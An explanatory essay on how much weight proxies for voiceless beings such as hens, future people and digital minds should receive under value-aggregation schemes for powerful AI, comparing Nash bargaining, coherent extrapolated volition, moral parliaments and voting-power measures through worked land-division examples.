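# How much weight proxies for voiceless beings should have in bargaining-based value aggregation

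## Voiceless beings, proxies and schemes for combining values

Value aggregation means combining the aims or interests of many parties into one guide for action. Parliaments do this by voting and markets by buying and selling. Several writers have proposed ways for a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to do it for everyone its actions affect. Some of these methods work like a negotiation, real or imagined, in which each party argues its own case and the outcome depends partly on how much weight each party has.

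Many beings are voiceless, meaning that a decision affects their interests but they cannot state those interests, negotiate or vote. They are voiceless for different reasons. A hen alive today shows its preferences through its behavior but cannot answer a questionnaire. A person who will be born in 2300 will be able to state their interests, but only after the decision has been made. Digital minds, meaning possible computer programs with experiences of their own, might produce fluent sentences without anyone knowing whether they feel anything. Aliens we have not met may be able to talk to each other but not to us. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) notes that other writers have also considered giving a say to plants, ecosystems and lifeless environments, though he thinks the case is weaker where nothing can suffer.

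Such beings can take part only through a proxy, which is a person, body or program that takes part on their behalf; some authors say guardian or trustee. Baum describes this as an available being trying to state the views that an unavailable one would have. His everyday example is an absent voter who hands a vote to a trusted associate. The hen is in a worse position than this voter, who chose the associate, gave instructions and can complain afterwards.

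Anyone who includes a proxy must also choose its weight, the number that determines how much it counts. Depending on the rule for combining values, a weight may be an exponent, a coefficient, a number of votes or a probability.

### Nash bargaining

In a bargaining problem, two or more parties can all gain by cooperating but disagree about which way to cooperate. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* offered a new treatment of this old economic problem, which also arises when a market has only one seller and one buyer.

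His solution needs two ingredients. One is the set of feasible outcomes, with a number (a utility) for how good each outcome is for each party; the set includes lotteries between outcomes. The other is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. For every feasible outcome that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, work out how much each party gains over that point and multiply the gains together. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product. For two parties with utilities u₁ and u₂ and disagreement utilities d₁ and d₂, it maximises

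(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

In an example using figures from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), option A is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, and option C is the reverse. Option B is worth 0.7 to each, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The products are 0 for A, 0 for C and 0.49 for B. Tossing a coin between A and C gives each party 0.5 on average, for a product of 0.25. B has the highest product, so the rule selects it as a compromise, though neither party ranks it first.

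Two features of the rule matter for voiceless beings. First, it maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which is zero if any party gains nothing, so every party gains something whenever a feasible outcome would benefit them all. Second, it doesn't compare one party's utility with another's. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the same option still has the largest product. The rule can therefore be applied without deciding how a hen's comfort compares with a human's. But if hens turned out to suffer ten times as intensely as anyone had thought, the outcome would not change unless someone adjusted their weight to reflect this. The weighted version of the rule allows such an adjustment by raising each party's gain to a power equal to its weight.

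The outcome of bargaining also depends a good deal on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no deal is reached. A party with little to gain from a deal can hold out for better terms. It is far from obvious where to set the disagreement point for beings that never had a bargaining position.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Nash's method takes each party's wishes as they are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed improving the wishes before combining them. Under his proposal, usually called CEV, an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

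Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition extends this to what a person would choose if they knew more facts, had more time to think, had improved themselves further in ways they would welcome, and had grown up more in the company of other people.

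The AI would then act where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Agreement counts for more when people hold a wish strongly and for less when they contradict themselves, so Yudkowsky denies that this is a majority vote. A clear, strong preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a confused, minor one of 60 per cent. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He gave no formula for any of this, and within two days of writing it he had demoted these rules from the starting design to features that a pleasant future might have. CEV therefore gives some wishes more weight than others, but nobody has specified the weights.

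In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret calls the set of beings whose volitions the AI combines the extrapolation base, and wants to widen it to all sentient beings. Yudkowsky starts with only the billions of humans alive today and lets them, once extrapolated, decide whether to include chimpanzees in a later round. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, also refers to currently existing humans. Under both versions, animals, future people and digital minds count only if present humans turn out to care about them.

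Human infants pose a problem for the scheme even though they belong to the species. Yudkowsky feared that an infant's volition, extrapolated by itself, might lack the moral and social complexity to want what adults would call rescue. He took this as one reason to favour a collective process over starting from separate individual volitions. In a collective process, the adult majority can overrule what the infant's mind alone would yield, so the adults act as something like a proxy with a very large weight.

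### The moral parliament

The third scheme was first proposed for a person who must act while unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability that the person gives it. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Suppose that someone gives 90 per cent probability to egoism, the view that one ought to pursue one's own good, and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of happiness. Bostrom expects this person to live mostly selfishly but to give some income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away their influence on other issues for the one they care about most. He called the model a kind of metaphor, roughly right but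 not fully specified.

The scheme has its delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with every option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The false belief gives even a small minority something to bargain with, whereas under ordinary majority rule a bloc with 51 per cent could ignore everyone else.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea further with a case about dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, listed here from most to least enjoyable for her. Of a hundred delegates, 40 hold that only human welfare matters and want the pie. Another 30 also count the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs, but treat that of clams as negligible, and want the linguine. Ten count all animals and want the curry. The remaining 20 forbid pork and will accept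 either of the other dishes. Newberry and Ord think that the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, since 60 delegates firmly oppose the pie, ten firmly oppose the clams and none strongly oppose the curry.

Their forecast is open to doubt. The 40 prefer linguine to curry as their second choice, and the 30 rank linguine first, so a deal among everybody except the ten could settle on linguine with clams. For curry to win, the ten need something to offer the other 90, and a single dinner gives them little to trade. Much depends on how strongly each bloc feels, which the example doesn't specify precisely.

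Pigs and clams have influence in this parliament only through the theories that count their interests, and the size of that influence depends on how likely a human thinks those theories are. Delegates could instead represent groups of beings, such as living humans, hens and the people of the next century, and the bargaining and voting could run as before. But while Kira's confidence in a theory tells us how many seats it should have, we have no comparable way to decide how many seats to give the hens.

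Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's method to the parliament's question. They treat moral theories as the bargaining parties and use the person's confidence in each theory as its exponent. However, they tentatively prefer at least one version of a rival rule, which multiplies each theory's scores by the person's confidence in it and adds the results.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

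Each of these schemes depends on choices that someone makes before combining any values. Baum sorts these choices into three kinds: standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them into a single view).

He illustrates the first two with self-driving cars. A car that learns how to drive from its passengers gives no standing to the people who live with its pollution. Measuring even a passenger's values is difficult, because she may drive fast but say, when asked, that people ought to drive in a way that saves energy. Her driving and her answers would lead to opposite settings. On aggregation, he points to the United States Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population, so a resident of a small state counts for more than a resident of a large one.

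How much weight to give a non-human's views is a question of aggregation. Baum asks whether those views should count the same as humans' only after he has dealt with who gets standing. That order is sensible, because granting a being standing doesn't settle how much weight it gets. The proxy's skill at representing a being's interests matters earlier, when those interests are measured. A cow cannot report its interests, and Baum points out that even with brain scans and records of behaviour, designers would have to make sweeping assumptions about what it is like to be a cow.

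Moret also argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". A process for combining values can include deliberation about who should have standing, but that deliberation depends on who had standing when it began. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Moret applies the argument directly to CEV, which leaves nearly every moral question to humanity's extrapolated wishes but fixes in advance that the wishes are humanity's. Yudkowsky had conceded the general point in 2004, when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

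Baum is right that there has to be a first answer, but he does not show that it lasts. His own example is also evidence that it can change, since the all-male electorate eventually extended the vote to women. If many different starting points led to the same outcome, an error at the start would do little more than cause delay. Yudkowsky allowed for that possibility and for the opposite one, that different starting points lead to different final arrangements. Hens left out of the first round would also depend on someone else to raise the matter, whereas the excluded women could argue, march and put pressure on their relatives.

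### One unit of land, humans and hens

A simple example shows what a weight does and does not change. Humans and a population of hens have one unit of land to divide, and a proxy negotiates for the hens. The hens get a share x, the humans get 1 − x, and each side's utility equals its share. If the two sides fail to agree, the land goes unused and both get nothing.

The unweighted Nash rule then maximises x(1 − x). This product is 0.09 if the hens get one tenth of the land, 0.21 if they get three tenths, and 0.25, its maximum, if they get half, so the rule divides the land evenly.

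Many people will think giving hens half the land is absurdly generous, while someone who has just learned how many hens there are may think it too little. The even split isn't a neutral default, because it results from counting two parties. If a second proxy is added for the same hens, with the same interests, the product becomes x · x · (1 − x), which is largest when the hens have two thirds of the land. Whoever decides the number of proxies therefore also decides how much weight the hens get, perhaps without noticing.

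A proxy can be admitted to the talks and still have no weight in them. Suppose the designers seat one proxy for the hens and give it a weight of zero. Any positive gain raised to the power of zero is one, so the hens' gain does not affect the product, and the humans take everything they can. But if the hens were sure of a tenth of the land without any deal, the rule would not let an agreement push them below that tenth, whatever their weight. With a weight of zero, they would get no part of what cooperation added.

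More weight also doesn't make a proxy better at representing the beings it stands for. If the hens want trees and dry soil to bathe in, but their proxy has enough weight to win half the land and turns all of that half into open lawn, a larger weight would only get them more lawn.

The result also depends on what is feasible. If nine tenths of the land lies under concrete that no hen can use, the hens' share cannot exceed one tenth. They get that tenth whether they have one proxy and equal weight or nine times the humans' weight. They might also do well with no weight at all, since humans who were fond of hens could fence off a quarter of a better plot for them.

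## What a given weight buys under different aggregation rules

Suppose the designers give the humans a weight of 80 per cent and the hens 20. There is still one unit of land to divide, and neither side gets anything if the talks fail. These weights only partly determine how much the hens count. Depending on the rule, the same 20 per cent gets the hens a fifth of the land, a seventeenth, a chance in a lottery for it, or nothing.

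| Rule | What the hens get | The same, if land does hens only a hundredth as much good |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Weighted sum, utility equal to the share | nothing | nothing |
| Weighted sum, utility equal to the square root of the share | 1/17 | 1/160,001 |
| Majority vote | nothing | nothing |
| Random dictator | a one-in-five chance of everything | a one-in-five chance of everything |

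### Multiplying and adding

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the weighted Nash rule for any number of parties. It selects the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here uᵢ(a) is what option a is worth to party i, dᵢ is what that party gets without a deal, and pᵢ is its weight. If utilities equal land shares and both disagreement payoffs are zero, the solution to the land problem is the hens' share x that maximizes (1 − x)^0.8 × x^0.2. The product is 0.58 if the hens get a tenth, 0.61 if they get a fifth and 0.59 if they get three tenths. It peaks at exactly a fifth, because slightly more land for the hens raises the product at a proportional rate of 0.2/x and lowers it, through the humans' loss, at a proportional rate of 0.8/(1 − x), and these rates are equal when x is 0.2.

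A weighted sum uses the same numbers as coefficients. If each side's utility equals its share of the land, and x is the hens' share, the total is 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x. Moving land to the hens adds 0.2 for every 0.8 it takes away, so the total is largest when the humans have all the land. The hens would still get no land at a weight of 49 per cent, but would get all of it at 51 per cent.

The hens do better if the first strip of land matters more than the last, as it probably does to anyone living on it. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, the weighted total is 0.8√(1 − x) + 0.2√x. This is largest when the shares are in the ratio of the squared weights, 0.64 to 0.04 (16 to 1), so the hens get 1/17 of the land, or just under 6 per cent. Under the weighted Nash rule, the hens still get a fifth with square-root utilities.

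The two rules are more similar than these results suggest. Maximising the weighted Nash product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains. A logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so leaving any party with nothing makes this sum infinitely negative, however small that party's weight. With a weight of one in a thousand, the hens get a thousandth of the land. People who think land should go wherever it does the most weighted good will see this as waste, but others will favour the rule because it gives every party to an agreement something.

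The weighted rule also prevents a group from accidentally gaining influence through extra proxies, provided the group's total weight is fixed first. Without weights, a second proxy for the same hens raised their share of the land from half to two thirds. If the hens' weight of 0.2 is instead split equally between two proxies with identical interests, the product contains x^0.1 × x^0.1, which equals x^0.2, so the hens still get a fifth. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. If the second proxy added its own 0.2, the hens would get a third of the land.

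Some voting schemes lack this property. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, train simple AI agents to act while unsure which moral theory is right. They describe a scheme in which each theory has a budget equal to its weight, and casting v votes uses v² of that budget. A theory with a weight of 60 per cent can cast √0.6, or about 0.77, votes and defeats a rival with 40 per cent, which can cast about 0.63. But splitting the rival into two equal variants that agree on the question gives each variant √0.2 votes, or about 0.89 in total, and together they win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the scheme for this reason. Under it, the hens' 20 per cent would lose to a united human side if one proxy held it and win if five proxies shared it equally.

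### Dividing the land or drawing lots for it

The random dictator rule draws one party by lot, with chances equal to the weights, and lets that party decide alone. The hens' proxy has a one-in-five chance of being drawn, and if it is, it takes all the land.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the weighted Nash bargaining solution is the same as the random dictator's lottery in one simple case. In that case, two parties want opposite things, the available choices are two options and every lottery between them, and the disagreement point is as bad for each party as its worst available outcome. If the land had to go whole to one side or the other, the weighted Nash solution would give the humans an 80 per cent chance of getting it and the hens a 20 per cent chance.

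If the land can be divided and utility equals the share, the Nash rule ranks giving the hens a fifth of it equally with giving them a one-in-five chance of the whole. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash approach. Their example is James, a donor who can't decide whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and feels drawn to splitting his budget. The Nash rule seems to support him, but it ranks tossing a weighted coin and giving all the money to the winning cause just as highly, and they doubt that people like James would be equally happy with the coin toss. They conclude that either the value of the money isn't proportional to the amount, or splitting is no better than giving it all to one cause.

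For the land, the first explanation is plausible. A fifth of the land gives the hens somewhere to live, while a one-in-five chance of getting all of it probably leaves them with nowhere. If utility is the square root of the share, both sides do better under the division than under the lottery (0.45 against 0.2 for the hens and 0.89 against 0.8 for the humans), so the Nash rule selects the division. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a defence of the coin, that if many donors each tossed one, their combined money would still end up divided. That defence does not apply when one decision covers everybody.

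Bargaining and the random dictator rule give different results once a decent compromise is available. Suppose the land is indivisible, but it could become an orchard where hens forage under the trees and people pick the fruit. Each side rates the orchard at 0.7, on a scale where having all the land is 1 and having none is 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, with utilities like these, the weighted Nash rule selects the compromise with certainty whenever both weights lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If the hens' weight is 0.2, it selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the orchard and a one-third chance that the humans get all the land. The humans' expected utility is then 0.8, the same as under the random dictator rule, but the hens' is 0.47 instead of 0.2.

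A random dictator would never choose the orchard, because it is nobody's first choice. The weighted sum doesn't select it either, since the orchard scores 0.7 and giving the humans everything scores 0.8. Adding the orchard as an option therefore more than doubles the value of the hens' 20 per cent under one rule but doesn't change it under the other two.

### When the size of a being's welfare matters

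The last column of the table covers the possibility that researchers might discover that any piece of land does hens only a hundredth of the good they had assumed. The weighted Nash rule would still give hens a fifth of the land, because rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change which division gives the largest product. This property, called scale invariance, also holds when disagreement payoffs are non-zero, because they shrink by the same factor.

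The weighted sum has no such property. With square-root utility, the hens' coefficient effectively falls from 0.2 to 0.002, and their share falls from 1/17 to 1/160,001. If hens instead turned out to gain a hundred times more from land than assumed, they would get 625/626 of it, even though their nominal weight would still be 20 per cent. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for a related worry, that a theory someone thinks very unlikely can determine a decision because it implies enormous stakes.

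Scale invariance seems desirable when aggregating moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", adding them gives the second theory far too much influence. They favour a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its probability and not on the size of its numbers. Nobody knows how many units of happiness equal one broken promise, so a rule that doesn't require an answer is attractive.

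Hens are different because how much a hen suffers is a fact about the hen, not a choice of unit. Many people would say that the division of the land should change if hens feel a hundredth of what we thought. The Nash rule can reflect this only through the weights. Cutting the hens' weight from 0.2 to 0.002 and leaving the humans' at 0.8 would reduce the hens' share to 1/401. Dividing the weight by the same factor of a hundred is a natural guess, but the formula does not justify it, and it would still require a way to measure the capacity for welfare.

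The result doesn't depend on the size of the unit used to measure a party's utility, but it does depend on the shape of that utility. If the humans' utility equals their share while the hens' is the square root of theirs, the weighted Nash rule gives the hens a ninth of the land instead of a fifth. The hens get much of their possible gain from the first strip, so the rule leaves more of the land to the humans. A proxy who honestly reported that hens are easily satisfied would therefore get them less land.

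Rescaling each party's utilities before adding them can make the sum insensitive to scale too. One of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods does this by equalising how much each theory's scores vary. For the hens, this would undo the hundredfold reduction, so they would get 1/17 again, or nothing if utility equals the share. Rescaling stops a party from gaining influence through large numbers, but it doesn't make the rule more likely to produce a compromise.

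Someone could also exploit rescaling. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is torn between a view that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has three reasonable applications and a fourth that proposes migraine research by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. The fourth is worth −50 on the all-animals view and 0 on the humans-only view, so neither favours it. But it greatly widens the range of scores on the all-animals view, so rescaling shrinks that view's differences between the three reasonable applications and reduces its influence over the choice among them.

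Anyone who controlled the menu could weaken the hens' proxy by adding an atrocious option that nobody intended to carry out. The Nash rule can be manipulated in the same way if the disagreement point is the worst option on the menu. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing both rules by calculating the range, or the worst case, only from options that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off.

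### Seats and power

In a majority vote, a party's weight is its number of seats, which may not reflect its power to affect the outcome. Suppose a parliament of 100 needs 51 votes to pass anything and the hens' proxies hold 30 seats. If the other blocs hold 45 and 25, no bloc can win alone but any two can win together, so all three have equal power. If the other blocs hold 51 and 19, the larger one wins every vote alone, and the hens' proxies have no power with their 30 seats.

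*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains how to measure voting power. Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that a more powerful voter is one who ends up on the winning side more often. If every voter decides by tossing a coin, even a voter who never affects the result wins half the time. Penrose therefore measured power as 2r − 1, where r is the proportion of all possible divisions of the votes in which the voter is on the winning side. This is also the probability that the voter could reverse the result by switching sides. Each bloc in the 45–30–25 parliament scores one half. With 51–30–19, the largest bloc scores one and the other two score zero.

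Two related measures express power as shares that add up to one. The Banzhaf index divides each voter's Penrose score by the total of all voters' scores. The Shapley–Shubik index is based instead on the payoff that a player could expect in a bargaining game. One way to calculate it is to imagine the voters joining the yes side one at a time, in random order, and count how often each turns a losing side into a winning one. On both indices, each bloc in the 45–30–25 parliament has a third of the power.

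A standard real example is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17. All the other states had an even number of votes, so their votes could never total exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's single vote would have mattered. Felsenthal and Machover give the three large states a Penrose score of 5/16 each, Belgium and the Netherlands 3/16 each, and Luxembourg zero.

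*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Otherwise, a weighted vote also needed the approval of at least four of the six states. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three states, so Luxembourg could complete the majority if Belgium and the Netherlands refused. That is one of the 32 ways in which the other five could vote, so Luxembourg's Penrose score under this procedure was 1/32, which is very little power. The textbook claim that Luxembourg had no power is true only of votes on Commission proposals.

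Alliances could change voting power far more. The same paper works out what happens if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first settle their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Each then has a Penrose score of 3/16, so Luxembourg is as powerful as its larger partners. A small bloc for hens might gain in the same way from a pact with the proxies for pigs and fish, but it would sometimes have to vote against the hens' interests.

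A party's power can rise even while its share of the votes falls. When the European Community expanded in 1973, Luxembourg received a second vote, but its share of the total dropped from nearly 6 per cent to under 4, according to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*. Yet Felsenthal and Machover found that Luxembourg gained power that year, as it did in 1981 and 1995, which they attribute mostly to blunders in allocating votes. The designers of a parliament with seats for hens could make the same mistake, so they should calculate the voting power those seats carry as well as their number.

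All these scores assume that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish the theoretical power these scores measure from the power a voter has in practice. The hens' 30 seats decide the outcome only when the blocs of 45 and 25 disagree. On questions where human interests align, such as whether to give up farmland, those two blocs might always vote together, leaving the hens with no power in practice.

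The order of voting matters too. Newberry and Ord describe three blocs of equal size choosing among options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. If the parliament votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins. Although the blocs have equal weight, whoever sets the agenda decides which of them gets its favourite.

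### Giving every seat the same value

Bostrom added an imaginary lottery to the moral parliament to remove the majority threshold, which in a parliament of 100 falls at the 51st seat. Newberry and Ord call this method proportional chances voting. In the imagined lottery, each seat adds one percentage point to the chance that the option it votes for wins, however the other seats are distributed.

Without negotiation, the result would be the random dictator rule again. But the delegates bargain first and can propose new options, and even a large majority has a reason to bargain, because a deal can remove the small chance of an outcome it hates. Suppose both sides rate the orchard at 0.9 instead of 0.7. Without a deal, the 80 human delegates can expect 0.8 and the 20 hen delegates 0.2, so both do better if all 100 vote for the orchard. Under ordinary majority rule, the human delegates would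 have no reason to discuss it.

An honest lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone opposed. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a "doomsday button" that only a theory with a weight of 0.1 per cent recommends pressing. If the agent draws lots at every step, it will almost certainly press the button eventually. Drawing once, over whole plans of action, would reduce the danger, but they doubt that this is practical when many teams deploy many agents and society's views keep changing. The same problem arises with the hens' 20 per cent. If the parliament drew lots for all the land every year, the humans would have an 89 per cent chance of losing all of it at least once in ten years.

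The moral parliament avoids this danger because its delegates expect a lottery that is never held. But counting the votes at the end can bring the threshold back. In the earlier example of an orchard that each side rates at 0.7, the human delegates won't agree to vote for it unanimously, because they expect 0.8 without a deal. They could instead agree that 20 of them will join the 20 hen delegates in voting for the orchard, while the other 60 vote to keep all the land. Under a real lottery, this deal would be reasonable because both sides would gain, with the humans expecting 0.88 and the hens 0.28. But when the votes are counted, keeping all the land wins by 60 to 40 and the hens get nothing for their cooperation.

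Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real delegates would see through the deception over time, but they can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. That stipulation works in one person's thought experiment, but an institution with human trustees speaking for hens couldn't rely on it and would have to choose between a real lottery and a real threshold.

### Which rule people find fair

A weight means little until someone has chosen a rule, so it would help to know which rule people think gives the better compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested this in *Intuitions of Compromise* with American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined that a local health department had asked them which of three proposals was the best compromise. Each proposal would affect three groups of 33 people, and the benefits were shorter waits, shorter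 journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

In one scenario, a proposal reduced the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for the first group and by 101 dollars for each of the other two, while another reduced it by 51 dollars for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. The main test used 18 scenarios in which the proposal with the largest sum was not the one with the largest product. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw a chart that showed the sum as an area, a chart that showed the product as a volume, or both.

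Responses matched the Nash product far more often than the sum. Among participants who saw charts, 145 to 165 of the 216 responses in each condition matched the product, and 24 to 38 matched the sum. When participants saw only numbers, 116 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. The product also did better than a rule based only on the worst-off group, and better than a sum with an inequality penalty at every penalty strength where the two rules disagreed.

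The responses without charts are noisier than that lead suggests. In scenarios where the sum and the product recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses chose it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With charts, 85 or more did. Moore and colleagues don't think people multiply in their heads, and the participants may simply have liked proposals that left nobody far behind. The sample was also unusual. Only 646 of 3,239 people passed the initial test in reading charts, and all of them had already completed at least 10,000 online tasks.

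The study's most important limitation for the hens' case is that all the groups were the same size. Moore and colleagues did this to keep the task simple, so they never tested how people respond to unequal weights. In the medical costs scenario, the weighted product stops favouring 51 dollars for everyone once the first group's weight falls below about 15 per cent, and instead favours an option that leaves that group worse off. This threshold assumes benefits are measured from zero, as in their formula. The study didn't test whether participants would switch too.

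As Moore and colleagues write it, the worst-off rule multiplies each group's benefit by its weight and then makes the smallest result as large as possible. When the weights are unequal, this favors the group with less weight, because that group needs more land to bring its result up to the other's. If the hens have a weight of 0.2 and the other group has 0.8, the hens get four fifths of the land, and their proxy could get them even more by asking for less weight.

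The participants were also judging between groups of people, with benefits in dollars, days, minutes or years that meant the same thing for everyone, so they never had to compare a human's gain with a hen's. Their preference for the product is evidence about how people like to share benefits among equals, and it may not hold when one of the parties is a flock of hens.

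## Whether voiceless beings need any weight of their own

Hens without a proxy may still get some land, because some humans care about hens. Suppose only humans take part in dividing the land, and each counts equally. Nine tenths of them want as much land as possible for people, and the other tenth want as much as possible for hens. Under the weighted Nash rule, the hens' supporters count as a party with a weight of 0.1, so the hens get a tenth of the land.

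Yudkowsky expected CEV to protect animals in this way, which would make a separate weight for them unnecessary. The argument has four steps:

1. What people want on reflection includes wishes about other beings as well as about themselves.
2. The method of combining wishes gives these wishes the same force as any others.
3. If animals deserve protection, enough people would come to want it after learning more and thinking longer.
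4. A separate weight would therefore be redundant if people came to care about animals. If they did not, it would impose a view that most people reject even on reflection.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that vegans wouldn't need to take control of the process to protect animals. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

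That is plausible where the majority has little at stake. Under a weighted sum, a tenth of humanity can outweigh the rest only if its members feel more than nine times as strongly. People might give up chicken fairly readily if a machine could make identical meat without the bird. Land is a harder case, because people can't use land set aside for hens.

The result also depends on how concern for hens is spread among people. Suppose nobody is devoted to hens, but everyone values land for hens a ninth as much as land for people. The average level of concern is the same as before. If utility is proportional to land, everyone's first choice is now to give the hens nothing, and every rule in the previous section follows that choice. With square-root utility, the hens get 1/82 of the land, far less than the tenth they got when they had a few devoted supporters.

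The third step relies on ideal reflection. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the scheme, argues that we can't assume CEV will deal with wild-animal suffering and sentient simulations by itself. Its first reason is that CEV will almost certainly never happen. A process that real institutions could run would probably work with people much as they are now and leave much of their present indifference in place.

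### Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving animals out

The Arbital text, which Moret dates to 2016, gives several reasons for not extrapolating the wishes of mammals. One is that we might be wrong to think mammals matter morally, and including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. If mammals do matter, humans would conclude this on reflection and could act on it then. Yudkowsky says that if humans would not reach that conclusion, including mammals wasn't right in the first place.

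His own account of what "right" means doesn't support that last claim. Arbital equates what a person means by "right" with what that person would want on reflection. A vegan who would, on reflection, want animals protected could then correctly say that protecting them is right, even if nine tenths of humanity would never agree.

How bad a permanent mistake would be also depends on the weight. If hens turn out to feel nothing and their proxy has a weight of 0.01, the weighted Nash rule wastes a hundredth of the land. If hens do feel, and people on reflection don't care, a weight of zero leaves the hens with nothing. If a fifth of humans would have backed the hens anyway, the proxy's 0.01 raises the hens' share only from 20 per cent to 20.8. Nobody knows in advance whether the optimists are right about human concern, so a small separate weight works as insurance, and it takes little land from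 other uses if they are right.

Yudkowsky also worries that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes. He imagines them outvoting humans and choosing a world where they rule as "God-Emperors" over other, suffering animals. This is a reason to limit the animals' weight, since with a hundredth of the total they couldn't outvote humans. It is also a reason to keep the animals included but have their proxy argue for their welfare instead of their extrapolated wishes.

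He concedes that these two reasons, taken alone, would also let the people who build the AI extrapolate only their own wishes, because including the rest of humanity could also be a mistake and other people's reflective wishes might also contain something horrible.

He therefore relies mainly on an argument about fairness to people who disagree. Some people care about animals and others don't, and the programmers have no particular reason to side with either group. Those who care can use part of their own influence to protect animals. Mammals don't sponsor the project, permit it or get angry when it ignores them, so they don't belong to the group whose members each expect a say. He treats the dead similarly. It might be nice to include the physicist Leo Szilard, but he can't object to being left out, and "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that covers everyone in current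 politics.

Yudkowsky does include some humans who can't complain, such as very young children and isolated tribes that have never heard of AI. He gives four reasons: ignoring them would be unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. All but the last also apply to some animals. A dog alive today may live in that future, and its owner might well take offence if the AI ignored it.

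Arbital also discusses a hypothetical case in which a humans-only base goes badly wrong for voiceless beings, because 90 per cent of people, even on reflection, would accept a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and giving them a single yes-or-no vote on the result of extrapolating humanity. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out anyone who, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The contributors then vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

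Under this plan, the artificial people are safe only if the contributors care about them. The filter has a similar weakness, because its effect depends on who counts as other people. If only humans count, it may keep people who respect other humans but torture computer programs, and if hens also count, it might exclude most of humanity.

### Counting each living human once

The fairness argument is compatible with the view that hens matter. The argument is that people who disagree about what matters can still agree to count each living human once. Arbital calls this a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out from the alternatives.

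The argument came up again in 2025 in the comments under *Moral Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author had long assumed that an AI aligned with human values would look after animals too, but now feared it might ignore farmed animals, shrimp and insects because so many humans do. The post therefore proposes aligning AI directly with all sentient beings, an idea it credits to Ronen Bar.

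One commenter, Julian Bradshaw, thought it not quite just that CEV takes only humans as a source of values. Bradshaw said that if humans made up only a quarter of a society of thinking, feeling beings, it would clearly be wrong for an AI in charge of it not to treat the rest as a primary concern. But Bradshaw also noted that few humans want their values to have the same weight as a mollusc's.

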